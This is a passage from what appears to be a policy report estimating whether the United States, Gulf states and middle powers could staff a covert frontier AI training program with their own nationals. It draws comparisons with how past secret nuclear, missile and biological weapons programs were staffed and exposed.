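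These figures allow a rough estimate of how many technical staff are citizens. Scher and colleagues counted roughly 5,000 at leading companies in 2025, but more than 1,000 of them were probably in China, and Google DeepMind employs many people in London. That leaves perhaps 3,000 in the United States. If 70 percent of them are foreign-born and only a quarter of those have naturalized, about 1,400 are citizens. If half are foreign-born and half of those have naturalized, 2,250 are citizens. The lower rate of naturalization is a guess, but the citizen share should be between half and three-quarters unless the companies differ greatly from the rest of the field.

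### What a clearance requires

The US government largely reserves secret work for citizens. Under an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995, only citizens are eligible for a full security clearance. An agency can give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to a particular project, but only to information the United States would share with the foreigner's own government, and only if investigators can check the previous ten years of the person's background. A British engineer might qualify, but a Chinese national almost certainly would not, because the United States shares hardly any secrets with China.

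Chinese nationals are also the largest group a citizens-only program would exclude. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 27 percent of the researchers at American institutions in the 2019 conference sample had a first degree from China, compared with 11 percent each from Europe and India.

Export rules add a second barrier. The government treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Just Security explains that some exemptions cover nationals of partner countries, but Chinese nationals need individual licenses. The government's policy is to refuse those licenses for weapons-related data. Export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so they exclude fewer people than clearance rules do.

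In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models, rather than chips, for the first time. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order on June 30. According to reporting cited by Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at all American laboratories from frontier models, but the industry objected.

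Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such a ban denies most of the laboratories' engineers access to their own models. Their 70 percent figure is for foreign-born staff, including naturalized citizens, so it does not show that most staff are foreign nationals. On the estimates above, the ban would exclude between a quarter and a half of the staff, and fewer if it spared permanent residents.

### The Gladstone report and its critics

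Harris and Harris doubt that citizenship is a good enough test. Former defense and intelligence officers told them that China's Ministry of State Security recruits informants by ethnicity as well as nationality. By the officers' account, it pressures people in America through relatives in China, starting with the relatives' health care or careers and going as far as imprisonment. Those people would include some American citizens. Harris and Harris conclude that a national superintelligence project would have to trade off security against the depth of its technical staff.

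They want the government to expand the limited-access program and find a way to "vet, clear, and hire" the best people from other countries. They also want a new clearance process, because security professionals told them that the Top Secret process is too slow and misses obvious information, such as a criminal record in another county. In their plan, a president would authorize companies to hire and dismiss people based on the new process's results.

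Much of this evidence is hard to check. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, but most of those they quote are anonymous, and they redacted parts of the text. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes OpenAI's reply that the claims about its security "appear outdated". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Perrigo that Chinese intelligence services are still far more capable than the companies' defenses.

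Just Security responds to the general worry about foreign staff, though not to Gladstone directly. It warns that treating every foreign national as a presumptive risk would push talent to rival countries. It proposes vetting people by their contacts and conduct instead, with more scrutiny for the few who could copy a model or disable its safeguards. Harris and Harris would probably accept most of that, and the disagreement is over how much suspicion having family in China should raise.

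Some naturalized citizens who could pass the checks might not volunteer for them, and Chinese Americans have some reason to be wary of the US government. Starting in 2018, it brought a series of high-profile indictments against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt the government had racially profiled them.

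Even a very strict rule would leave a usable pool. If half of the naturalized citizens in the lower estimate came from China and the program refused all of them, the pool would shrink from 1,400 citizens to about 1,150. Accepting only native-born citizens would leave about 900.

### Who would agree to join

The government can't order civilian engineers to join a project, and some would refuse. Harris and Harris say proper security would include inquiries into family and travel, monitoring of communications, and inspection of personal phones, and they favor a remote site. They concede that people used to life in San Francisco may not accept this, but suspect that many of the best would because they see superintelligence as a calling.

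That suspicion concerns a project with public backing. A covert program that broke an agreement would have a harder time recruiting, since some people work at these companies because they fear what uncontrolled AI could do. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of the resistance. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to drop limits on certain military uses. Anthropic's executives chose to refuse, and nobody has measured how many of their engineers agree. An acute crisis with China might also change many minds, so a refusal rate of half is only a working assumption.

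### The government's own scientists

The government already employs thousands of cleared scientists. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers for secret simulations, and their engineers know how to keep tens of thousands of processors working together. Those engineers could probably fill many of the cluster-software jobs, as China's military supercomputer engineers could. It is less clear that government staff could do the pretraining, because there is no public sign that a national laboratory or intelligence agency has trained a general-purpose model near the frontier.

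Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, doubts that the government could. In an assessment with Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen wrote that the United States is a large customer of a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away ...".

In June 2026 President Trump ordered measures that could narrow the gap. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, and to plan high-security computing sites for advanced AI. Agencies are also to help willing companies vet their staff and to start building a reserve of outside experts the government can call on. The memorandum is mainly about adopting commercial models, though it lets agencies develop their own when a commercial one is unsuitable.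 These measures don't amount to a covert program, but if carried out, they would give the government cleared experts and secure computers.

### What visa policy changes

Recent visa restrictions hardly affect the number of citizens available now, but they affect who will be a citizen in ten years, since almost half of the citizens with computing doctorates came from abroad.

*Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the fight over the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. In September 2025 the administration introduced a $100,000 fee for certain petitions. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, and the government has appealed. The administration has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265. Rahman adds that it has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other companies from a program that some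 foreign workers need for permanent residence. The administration also wants to end the 60 days that workers have to find a new job after losing one.

Anthropic warned investors in October that immigration policy could make it harder to recruit, and that the government might single out its employees for visa action because of the company's views on AI regulation. Rahman found that the government had approved 219 people for H-1B visas at Anthropic since fiscal year 2021. This figure is a poor count of the company's foreign staff because it leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas, and may include some who have left.

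High fees matter little to companies that pay AI researchers millions of dollars. Uncertainty probably matters more, especially for students deciding where to start a career. If fewer of them come, a citizens-only rule will exclude fewer of the companies' employees, but young Americans will also have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.

### The three staffing figures

The table uses the lower estimate of 1,400 citizens and assumes that half of them have worked on a large training run or a very large cluster. The last column assumes that half of those people would refuse or fail the checks.

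| Program | Experienced people needed | Share of 700 experienced citizens | Share of 350 willing and cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 25 | 4% | 7% |
| Middle | 50 | 7% | 14% |
| High | 150 | 21% | 43% |

The United States could staff the low and middle programs with citizens alone. Its position on the middle program is close to China's. China would need about 9 percent of its experienced nationals if half of its laboratories' technical staff had such experience. The high program looks difficult in both countries. In the United States, it would take more than 40 percent of the available people from companies competing for them, and the loss would show in those companies' products.

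Citizens could fill the other jobs. Even in the high program, the 850 less experienced staff equal about 3 percent of the number of citizens with computing doctorates, and most of these jobs don't require a doctorate.

A citizens-only rule would still exclude many of the most experienced people, perhaps half of them. The loss would matter most among the few people a company would trust with its largest training run. David Luan estimated that there were fewer than 150 of them, presumably across the industry. If 100 work in the United States and half are citizens, 50 would be eligible, and some of those might refuse. A program needs only a handful, but it could not be selective, and losing one to a rival or a failed background check would matter. Senior people have had longer to naturalize, so more than half may be citizens.

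### Keeping it quiet in an open industry

American AI researchers often change employers and talk about their work. Most of Meta's 11 named recruits came from rival companies, and the memo that gave their birthplaces reached The New York Times. Harris and Harris say that they heard about unreleased training runs as early as 2020, while working as independent researchers, and that leaks remain extremely common. Researchers recommend one another for jobs, so a well-known engineer's friends would soon notice if the engineer stopped answering questions about work.

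California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks at the companies that build the strongest models. If the program were classified, its staff could lawfully report wrongdoing to inspectors general and congressional committees, but they would commit a crime if they gave secrets to a reporter. An engineer who objected to a breach of an agreement could therefore tell members of Congress, some of whom might oppose the program.

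The US government is much better at secrecy than American AI companies. Since the Manhattan Project it has run a permanent system of classified laboratories, with guarded sites, routine checks on staff and work divided so that few people know the whole. Companies with little experience of such rules would have to adopt them quickly. California law could make this harder, because an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an employee must disclose the inquiry and offer a copy of the report. Just Security cites testimony that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

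A citizens-only rule would also alert the people it excludes. If a project inside a company took 50 citizens from mixed teams, their foreign colleagues would see who had left and could guess why. Hundreds of those colleagues might be Chinese nationals, whose relatives Beijing can pressure. Anthropic publicly announced the June order within hours because it had to explain why its models had stopped working. Customers wouldn't notice a secret project, but managers would still have to give the remaining staff some explanation.

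## Could the Gulf states or other middle powers do without foreign staff?

A citizens-only rule would exclude perhaps half of the most experienced AI staff in the United States and still leave enough for a program, but it would leave the United Arab Emirates with almost none. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are buying chips on a scale few countries can match, but they depend heavily on foreigners to use them. South Korea, France and some other middle powers have fewer chips but many more trained people of their own.

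### Who built the Emirates' models

Two state-funded institutions in Abu Dhabi build most of the UAE's large models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government laboratory, makes the Falcon series. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university that took its first students in 2021, makes the K2 series and works on the Arabic-language Jais series.

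TII released Falcon 180B in September 2023, 16 months before DeepSeek-R1 came out. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, close to DeepSeek-R1's total. Much of the expertise was French. Several of the engineers came from LightOn, a Paris company that worked with TII, and some of them soon left to found another Paris company, Adaptive ML.

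The later Falcon models are smaller, and some of the team's senior people still come from French universities. *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 authors for a family of models with up to 34 billion parameters, but doesn't give their nationalities. Zuo, who leads the Falcon team, earned two degrees in France before completing a doctorate at Paris-Saclay in 2022, according to NVIDIA's *Jingwei Zuo*. A senior engineer on the team also trained in France, according to NVIDIA's *Dhia Eddine Rhaiem*. Hakim Hacid, who heads the research unit, was already in the Emirates, at Zayed University, when he joined in 2022, according to TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Appoints Dr. Hakim Hacid Chief Researcher* (2024).

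One recent project probably included more Emiratis. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presents a model for the Emirati dialect, and the first three people on its byline have family names common in the Emirates. Names are weak evidence of citizenship, though, and a team can teach an existing model a dialect without having run a large pretraining job.

The strongest Emirati model is K2-Horizon, which MBZUAI (2026) released in September. The university's Institute of Foundation Models built it from offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, which were meant to draw talent from "the world's leading AI centers". Han and colleagues name 94 contributors, again without nationalities. They credit the project's design and leadership to Eric Xing, the university's president, who came from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Zhengzhong (Hector) Liu, who runs the Silicon Valley office.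 Eighteen people worked on pretraining, apart from the data. At least one of them, Joel Hestness, works for the American chip company Cerebras and helped develop the method that the team used to carry its settings from small models to large ones.

This team has done training runs of the size a covert program would start with. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 24 billion for each token. It was trained on about 17 trillion tokens before the final stage of training. That works out to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A smaller model in the family uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token and took about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Either run would exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty.

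K2-Horizon is still well behind the frontier. In a follow-up, *Jais 3* (2026), MBZUAI worked with Cerebras and Inception42, a company linked to the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, to adapt the K2-Horizon models to Arabic. They compared the largest adapted model with closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on ten tests of multi-step work, such as fixing software and searching the web. Each of the three outperformed it on at least eight. On a test of using outside software tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93 percent of the tasks and the largest Jais 3 model 69 percent.

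G42 also supplies much of the hardware. *K2-Think* (2025), the paper on MBZUAI's earlier reasoning model, thanks G42 for computing infrastructure and expertise in evaluation. Peng Xiao, who runs G42, was born in China and educated in the United States, and gave up American citizenship to become an Emirati.

### How many Emiratis have the training

MBZUAI's graduation figures are the best public evidence on Emirati specialists. Its class of 2026 had 140 graduates from 23 countries, including 30 Emiratis, and 11 of the 140 earned doctorates, according to MBZUAI's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed attends Mohamed bin Zayed University* (2026). A year earlier, 20 of 104 graduates were Emirati, including the first Emirati to earn a doctorate there, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI graduates record AI cohort*. If about a fifth of every class was Emirati, the university has trained between 65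 and 95 Emiratis since it opened.

Those graduates could fill many of the 35 jobs in the low staffing estimate that need no frontier experience. But the estimate also calls for 25 people who have worked on a large training run. Most of the graduates have master's degrees, and few can have done that work.

Broader measures make the Emirates look much stronger because they count all residents, not only citizens. *UAE ranks first for AI talent density in Middle East* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports an index that places 0.7 percent of the world's 3 million "AI talents", or 21,000 people, in the Emirates and 0.4 percent in Saudi Arabia. The Economist counted 28 lead authors based in the Emirates at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Those 28 may include few Emiratis, since citizens are only about a tenth of the population.

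The Emirates' pool of AI workers is also growing through immigration. A Stanford report based on LinkedIn profiles found a net inflow of 4.4 AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members in the Emirates, against 1.22 in the United States, according to The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026). This inflow strengthens the country in AI but does not reduce its reliance on foreigners. Nearly 80 percent of MBZUAI's graduates take jobs in the country within a year, but this high retention mostly reflects foreign graduates staying for at least a while.

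### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has nearly 20 million citizens, about 20 times as many as the Emirates. Its leading research university, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), still depends on foreign professors. Five of its 148 faculty were Saudi in 2018, and six of 183 were in 2021, according to KAUST (2021). The student body is changing faster. Saudis were 35 percent of the 1,851 students in 2025 and a record 52 percent of the latest graduates, KAUST (2025) reports. These roughly 650 Saudi students study every science the university teaches, including marine biology and desalination, so only some are potential AI staff.

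Saudi Arabia's national AI company, Humain, belongs to the country's Public Investment Fund. It absorbed the state data authority's model-building team and hired specialists from other state-backed companies, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite*. In August 2025 it released ALLaM 34B, an Arabic model it had trained from scratch. Humain (2025) credits more than 120 AI specialists, 35 of them with doctorates, and says the work was done "by Saudis, with global talent alongside them".

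Humain doesn't say how many of the 120 are Saudi. If half are, Saudi Arabia has about 60 nationals who have helped build a language model from scratch, more than the public record shows for the Emirates. But that model is much smaller than a frontier model, and some of the 120 may be product or data staff. A government also has a political reason to emphasize the local members of such a team.

Humain has ordered far more chips than it has staff to use. Fortune (2025) reported a deal to put 150,000 Nvidia chips in data centers in Riyadh, and another to build a 500-megawatt site for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Riyadh order alone is 75 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, while Saudi Arabia had perhaps half as many people as DeepSeek who could train such a model. Much of the hardware is for foreign customers, who bring their own engineers.

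Recruiting Saudis who work abroad would add a little to the workforce. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi academics expand presence across leading US universities* (2025) describes a growing group of Saudi professors in the United States, but their fields range from bioengineering and computer science to law and media. No big American AI company is known to employ many Saudis whom the state could call home.

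### Training, visas and new citizens

Both governments are trying to reduce their dependence on foreigners. Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, which oversees TII, started NexTech to bring Emiratis into its laboratories and had filled 45 of 125 places at launch, according to Warner's *Abu Dhabi launches 'NexTech' scheme to develop next generation of Emirati talent*. OECD's *Harnessing FDI for the UAE's digital transformation and skills development* lists a National Program for Coders and a policy of moving more citizens into private companies, along with special visas for skilled foreigners. KAUST's Ibn Rushd program prepares Saudis for faculty posts.

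By 2026 these schemes had produced more beginners than experts. MBZUAI is training 80,000 federal employees as "agentic AI experts", which in practice means teaching them to use AI systems at work. The 30 Emiratis in its class of 2026 are much closer to what a frontier program needs, and a few years on the K2 or Falcon teams could make some of them experienced engineers. At the present rate, the Emirates might have a few dozen such engineers by the early 2030s. Saudi Arabia could reach that number sooner if Humain trains larger models with a mostly Saudi team.

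The Gulf states can get nationals faster by giving foreign experts citizenship. The Emirates changed its rules in 2021 so that scientists and other specialists could become Emirati without giving up their old nationality, and Saudi Arabia has granted citizenship to selected scientists and doctors. A program staffed by such people would count as staffed by nationals, but naturalizing them would add little secrecy. A naturalized researcher still has family, former colleagues and a long public record abroad, and may still have the old passport.

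### Middle powers with their own experts

South Korea has the most complete domestic talent pipeline among the middle powers. It keeps most of the researchers it educates, and its leading technical university, KAIST, was a large contributor to the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Korean companies also build large models. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to compete for state chips and data in a program for "sovereign" models, which they had to train from scratch. Five months later it cut the number to three, eliminating Naver, the country's largest search company, which had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen in its entry.

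SK Telecom's entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about the same as the largest K2-Horizon model. Its report lists 25 core contributors. If the other four teams had cores of the same size, South Korea would have about 125 people with recent experience of large training runs. The middle estimate for a covert program is 50 people, or two in five of them. Their employers are Korean companies that depend on the government's goodwill, but taking so many people would wreck several public projects, and everyone who follows the competition would notice.

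A country can gain frontier skills at home from foreign employers, as France did with the founders of Mistral, its best-known AI company. Arthur Mensch came from Google DeepMind's Paris office, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta's laboratory in the same city. All three had studied at leading French schools. In 2025, Mistral trained Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, on 3,000 Nvidia chips. Mistral hires internationally, so not all of its staff are French, but there are also French engineers at Meta, Google and the many smaller companies in Paris. Some emigrants also keep ties to France. Yann LeCun, who spent most of his career in the United States and was Meta's chief AI scientist, chose Paris for the headquarters of his new company.

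Britain probably has more people with frontier experience than France. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its engineers there help to build Gemini, which is far stronger than any model made by a British-owned company. The number of British nationals among those engineers is unknown. If 1,000 technical staff work in London, 30% are British and half of those have worked on a large training run, there are 150 experienced nationals, three times the middle estimate. But they all work for Google, an American company, which would notice within days if 50 senior engineers left and could infer from their silence that they had not joined a competitor.

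Israel is in a similar position, with a smaller population, but its system of reserve duty is an important advantage. Many of its best engineers work at the local offices of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but most have done military service and can still be called up. After the attack of October 2023, the army called up reservists, including some who had worked on language models at American companies. They helped its signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, train a model on intercepted Arabic conversations. This is the clearest known case of a state using the law to take AI engineers from foreign employers at short notice for secret work. The project did not stay secret for long, as a former officer spoke about it at a conference in Tel Aviv, and by March 2025 journalists had confirmed it with other former officials. The model was also far less ambitious than a frontier model. The largest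 public Israeli model is probably AI21 Labs' Jamba Large, with 398 billion parameters.

Japan has plenty of engineers but fewer frontier researchers. SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the telecoms group SoftBank, has built a Japanese language model with 460 billion parameters. Researchers have also trained a small language model on almost 14,000 processors of the state's Fugaku supercomputer, so some of them know how to run training on a very large machine. But two of the three founders of Sakana AI, Japan's best-known AI startup, are foreigners who had worked at Google, which suggests a shortage of local research leaders. Japan could probably find 50 experienced nationals, but if it can't, it has few emigrants to call home.

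Russia has a strong tradition in mathematics and computing, but its minister for digital development said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, left in 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine. Sber, the state-controlled bank, has since trained GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has 702 billion parameters, and released a preview in November 2025. Yandex, the other large developer, built YandexGPT 5 Pro on weights from Qwen, which suggests that it could not spare the chips or the people to do all the work itself. Many emigrants left because of the war or to avoid fighting in it, and they are unlikely to return for a secret state project.

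India exports more of its talent than any other country in this group, and had no more NeurIPS lead authors in 2025 than the Emirates. Its best-known model trained from scratch, Sarvam-105B, came out in February 2026. The government had given Sarvam AI, the company that built it, access to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Sarvam's two founders both earned doctorates abroad and later returned to India.

Enough Indian researchers work abroad to change this picture. If India-educated people still made up 11 percent of researchers at American institutions in 2025, as they did in 2019, they accounted for roughly 900 of that year's NeurIPS authors. India does not allow dual citizenship, so those who have become Americans are no longer Indian nationals. The rest include many people on H-1B visas, most of which go to Indians, and the new fees and delays give them a reason to consider leaving. If a tenth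 of the 900 came home, India would gain about 90 published researchers, a minority of whom would have worked on a large training run. It might gain more from returning engineers who don't publish.

### Three groups

The table sorts these states by whether they could fill the middle staffing estimate. It lists one recent model from each state, with its total parameter count where the developer has published it. Parameter count is a poor measure of a model's quality.

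| State | A recent model | How it could staff a program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | A.X K1 (519 billion) | From nationals at home |
| France | Mistral Large 3 (675 billion) | From nationals at home |
| United Kingdom | Gemini, with American colleagues | From nationals at home |
| Israel | Jamba Large (398 billion) | From nationals at home |
| Japan | SB Intuitions' model (460 billion) | From nationals at home, with little to spare |
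| Russia | GigaChat 3 Ultra (702 billion) | Only by recalling emigrants |
| India | Sarvam-105B (105 billion) | Only by recalling emigrants |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM 34B (34 billion) | With imported staff |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-Horizon (375 billion) | With imported staff |

Russia is the hardest country to classify. Sber's team could perhaps supply enough people for the low estimate, and the government, which controls the bank, could reassign them without anyone else's consent. The middle estimate looks out of reach unless emigrants return. Israel could also drop to a lower category, because a program of 50 people would take a large part of its small talent pool.

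The quality of a country's models is a poor guide to whether it could do without foreign staff. The Emirates has a better claim to a near-frontier model than Japan or India does, but it would still be the least able to continue if its foreign staff left. *Jais 3* reports that the largest Jais 3 model completed 74 percent of the tasks on a coding test, compared with 21 percent for Mistral Small 4, a French model with 119 billion parameters. Mistral sells larger models, so the gap partly reflects size. Still, the result is a reminder that hired teams can do very good work. For a secret program, the only problem with hiring them is that other people know about it.

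### What imported staff would cost in secrecy

The staff of a secret Gulf program would include people whom several other governments could question. The K2-Horizon team works in three countries, and American and French law applies to the people in two of its offices. To make that team's work secret, the UAE would have to close those offices or move their staff to Abu Dhabi. Some would refuse, and they would know why the institute had asked. The institute's openness also helps attract its staff. Xing has said that the most important technology of the time should be "built with the world, not kept from it", and researchers who joined for that reason would be poor recruits for a secret project.

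Foreign experts also leave. TII lost some of the people who built its largest model to a startup in Paris, and such departures are common because most foreigners stay in the Gulf for only a few years. A state that needs to replace a tenth of its specialists every year must keep recruiting abroad for as long as the program lasts, and anyone it approaches could report the program. Libya's secret nuclear program had the same weakness because it depended on foreign suppliers, while Pakistan could build its own around a national who had worked in the Netherlands.

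The United Arab Emirates has already run one secret technical program with imported staff. Project Raven hired more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives to hack the phones and computers of the state's targets. In 2019 Reuters published an account of the program based largely on Lori Stroud, a former employee of the US National Security Agency who had objected when she found that the team was spying on Americans. In 2021 three of the former operatives agreed to pay $1.68 million to settle criminal charges in the United States.

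Project Raven also shows that a program can employ foreign staff for years before the public learns of it. By the time Reuters described Raven, Emirati managers had been moving the work from Americans to their own citizens. The US government knew about part of the program from the start, because the American contractor that first hired the operatives needed an export license. A frontier program in the Gulf would be harder to hide from foreign governments, since the chips, the cloud software and many of the senior people all come from countries that would be looking for it.

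### Borrowed staff and open models

A state without enough experts could ask an allied government to lend it engineers who have security clearances and already know how to keep secrets. The ally would have no reason to expose a project it had joined. South Korea or Japan might do this with the United States, and a Gulf state might do it with the United States or China. But few countries have experts to lend, and those that do would want control in return. If China supplied the 50 experienced people for a cluster in the Gulf, the program would be more Chinese than Emirati. The ally would also share the blame for breaking an agreement, and it would take that risk only if it wanted the program for itself.

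A cheaper option is to download a strong open model, which anyone can do without permission. The state then skips pretraining, the job for which experience is scarcest, and needs people only for the later stages. Jais 3's team, for example, started from the finished K2-Horizon models, trained them further on Arabic and English, and then trained them on tasks that software could check. The new models also scored 7 to 16 points higher than the originals on the coding test. For K2-Horizon's largest model, the final stage of training had taken only 13 days.

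Open releases also pass on some of the experience that usually stays inside a company. Han and colleagues published the records of 58 training runs, along with 380 intermediate versions of their models, the training data and the software. An engineer who has never managed a large run can study how these went, including how the measurements changed from day to day. Logs usually don't record why someone intervened, so they shorten the training an engineer needs on real runs but don't replace it.

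A state that builds on open models is limited by what others have released. The best open model of similar size in the Jais 3 comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, completed 86 percent of the coding tasks, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 88 percent. An Emirati, Indian or Japanese team could start from it now and be ahead of anything their own countries have built. After an agreement, new open models would stop appearing. A state that had never learned to pretrain its own could keep improving an ageing one for a year or two with a small staff of nationals. To go much further, it would need the experienced researchers it lacked at the beginning, who by then would be under watch.

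## How were past secret weapons programs staffed, and what gave them away?

No covert frontier AI program has come to light, so the nearest evidence comes from secret weapons programs. Like the Gulf states today, several of the states that ran them had few nationals with the relevant expertise. The table compares eight programs. Most of the staff totals include builders and factory workers, but the estimates for an AI program don't, so only South Africa's figure is close to comparable.

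| Program | Technical leaders | Where they trained | Staff | How outsiders found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project (US) | Americans, European refugees, a British team | US and Europe | About 125,000 at the peak | Soviet spies inside it |
| Soviet bomb | Nationals, with German specialists in support | Mostly at home | Hundreds of thousands | Supply orders, then debris from the first test |
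| Chinese bomb and missiles | Nationals, with Soviet advisers until 1960 | Mostly abroad | No reliable total | Photographs from aircraft and satellites |
| Pakistani bomb | Nationals | Mostly abroad | Thousands | Purchases in Europe |
| Iraqi bomb, before 1991 | Nationals | Mostly abroad | 10,000 to 27,000 | Defectors, and inspectors after a lost war |
| South African bomb | Nationals | At home and abroad | 1,000 in all, 300 at once | A satellite image in 1977, then the government's own statement |
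| Soviet biological weapons | Nationals | Mostly at home | About 70,000 | An anthrax leak, then defectors |
| Libyan bomb | A few nationals, foreign suppliers | Little public record | Few specialists | A seized shipment, then the government's own statement |

### Programs led by returnees

Returnees held most of the senior posts in China's program. Qian Xuesen, who led the missile work, had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The US government accused him of communist ties in 1950 and kept him in the country until 1955, when it let him leave after talks with Beijing about American prisoners. Deng Jiaxian, who led the theoretical design of the first atomic bomb, had gone home in 1950 with a doctorate from Purdue University. Wang Ganchang, who directed explosives experiments for the bomb, had earned a doctorate in Berlin in the 1930s.

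In 1999 the Chinese government awarded medals to 23 scientists for their work on the country's first nuclear weapons, missiles and satellite. Twenty-one of them had studied or worked abroad. One of the other two, Yu Min, supplied central ideas for the hydrogen bomb, so a scientist trained in China could do the hardest work. The medals went to leaders, though, and most of the engineers below them had probably trained in China.

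A job abroad could help a weapons program more than a degree. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium. From 1972 to 1975 he worked in Amsterdam for a firm that did research for Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. Enrichment raises the share of the rare kind of uranium that a bomb needs. Khan translated secret documents, took home designs and the names of suppliers, and built a centrifuge plant at Kahuta. He is the closest historical match to an engineer who leaves a leading AI company with its unpublished methods.

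The leaders of Iraq's nuclear weapons program had studied in the West. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Education and Training*, Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran the program, earned a doctorate in Britain and spent several years at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Other senior staff had degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Florida State University, the University of Wisconsin and the Colorado School of Mines. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Saddam and ISIS Killed Iraqi Science* describes how Iraq, in its early years as a state, had already sent large numbers of bright students to Britain, some of whom went into the newest sciences.

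The Institute found that these students generally learned of the weapons program only after finishing their degrees and going home, where Jaffar had first pick of the graduates and few could refuse him. To a foreign university, they would have looked like ordinary physics students. GAO's *Difficulties in Determining if Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979), a study by the US Congress's auditors, concluded that nobody could estimate how much such training helped weapons programs, because nobody could establish the intentions of the students or their governments. The US government also had no system for noticing an unusual number of students from one country in weapons-related fields.

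Estimates of the total staff of Iraq's nuclear weapons program vary. Davis and Kay's *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) gives 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. A September 1991 press report, *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (reproduced by the Wisconsin Project), put the total at 10,000 or more. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* estimates that there were probably only a few hundred key experts, about as many as in the middle estimate for a covert AI program.

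Iraq wanted to avoid relying on foreign experts for a subject as sensitive as nuclear weapons, according to *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons* (O'Neill 2001), which drew on interviews with Khidhir Hamza, a former leader of the bomb-design work. How far Iraq succeeded depended on whether the method was public. For one enrichment method, which used giant magnets to separate uranium atoms by weight, the Iraqis started from unclassified American data on the Manhattan Project's machines and improved on those machines with modern electronics. Davis and Kay judged that this put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

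Centrifuge designs were secret, so Iraq needed help with them. In late 1989, 22 members of its centrifuge team took a welding and piping course at Interatom, a German company that also built equipment for Urenco. One manager slipped into a room and pressed an oily sheet of paper against a sensitive valve to record its dimensions. A German centrifuge expert showed visiting Iraqis a carbon-fiber rotor, the part that spins. Even so, the Iraqis told inspectors that they had made little progress with centrifuges. Iraqi engineers got much further with the enrichment method they could read about in published work.

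### Programs that trained their own people

The Soviet Union had built up its own nuclear physics over two decades, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. Igor Kurchatov, the Leningrad physicist who led the bomb project, had trained at home. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that analysts at the American research institute RAND read Soviet papers from 1939 and 1940 and judged the country's nuclear physics as advanced as any. In 1940 two young Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, were the first to show that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves.

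A few leaders of the Soviet bomb project had foreign training. Yulii Khariton, the chief weapon designer, had a Cambridge doctorate. Pyotr Kapitsa, the best-known Soviet physicist, had worked at Cambridge for 13 years when the Soviet government stopped him from returning there after a visit home in 1934, an early version of today's exit bans. It then bought his laboratory equipment from the university and gave him an institute in Moscow. Holding him did little for the bomb. Kapitsa joined the project in 1945, quarreled with Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief in charge of it, and left within months.

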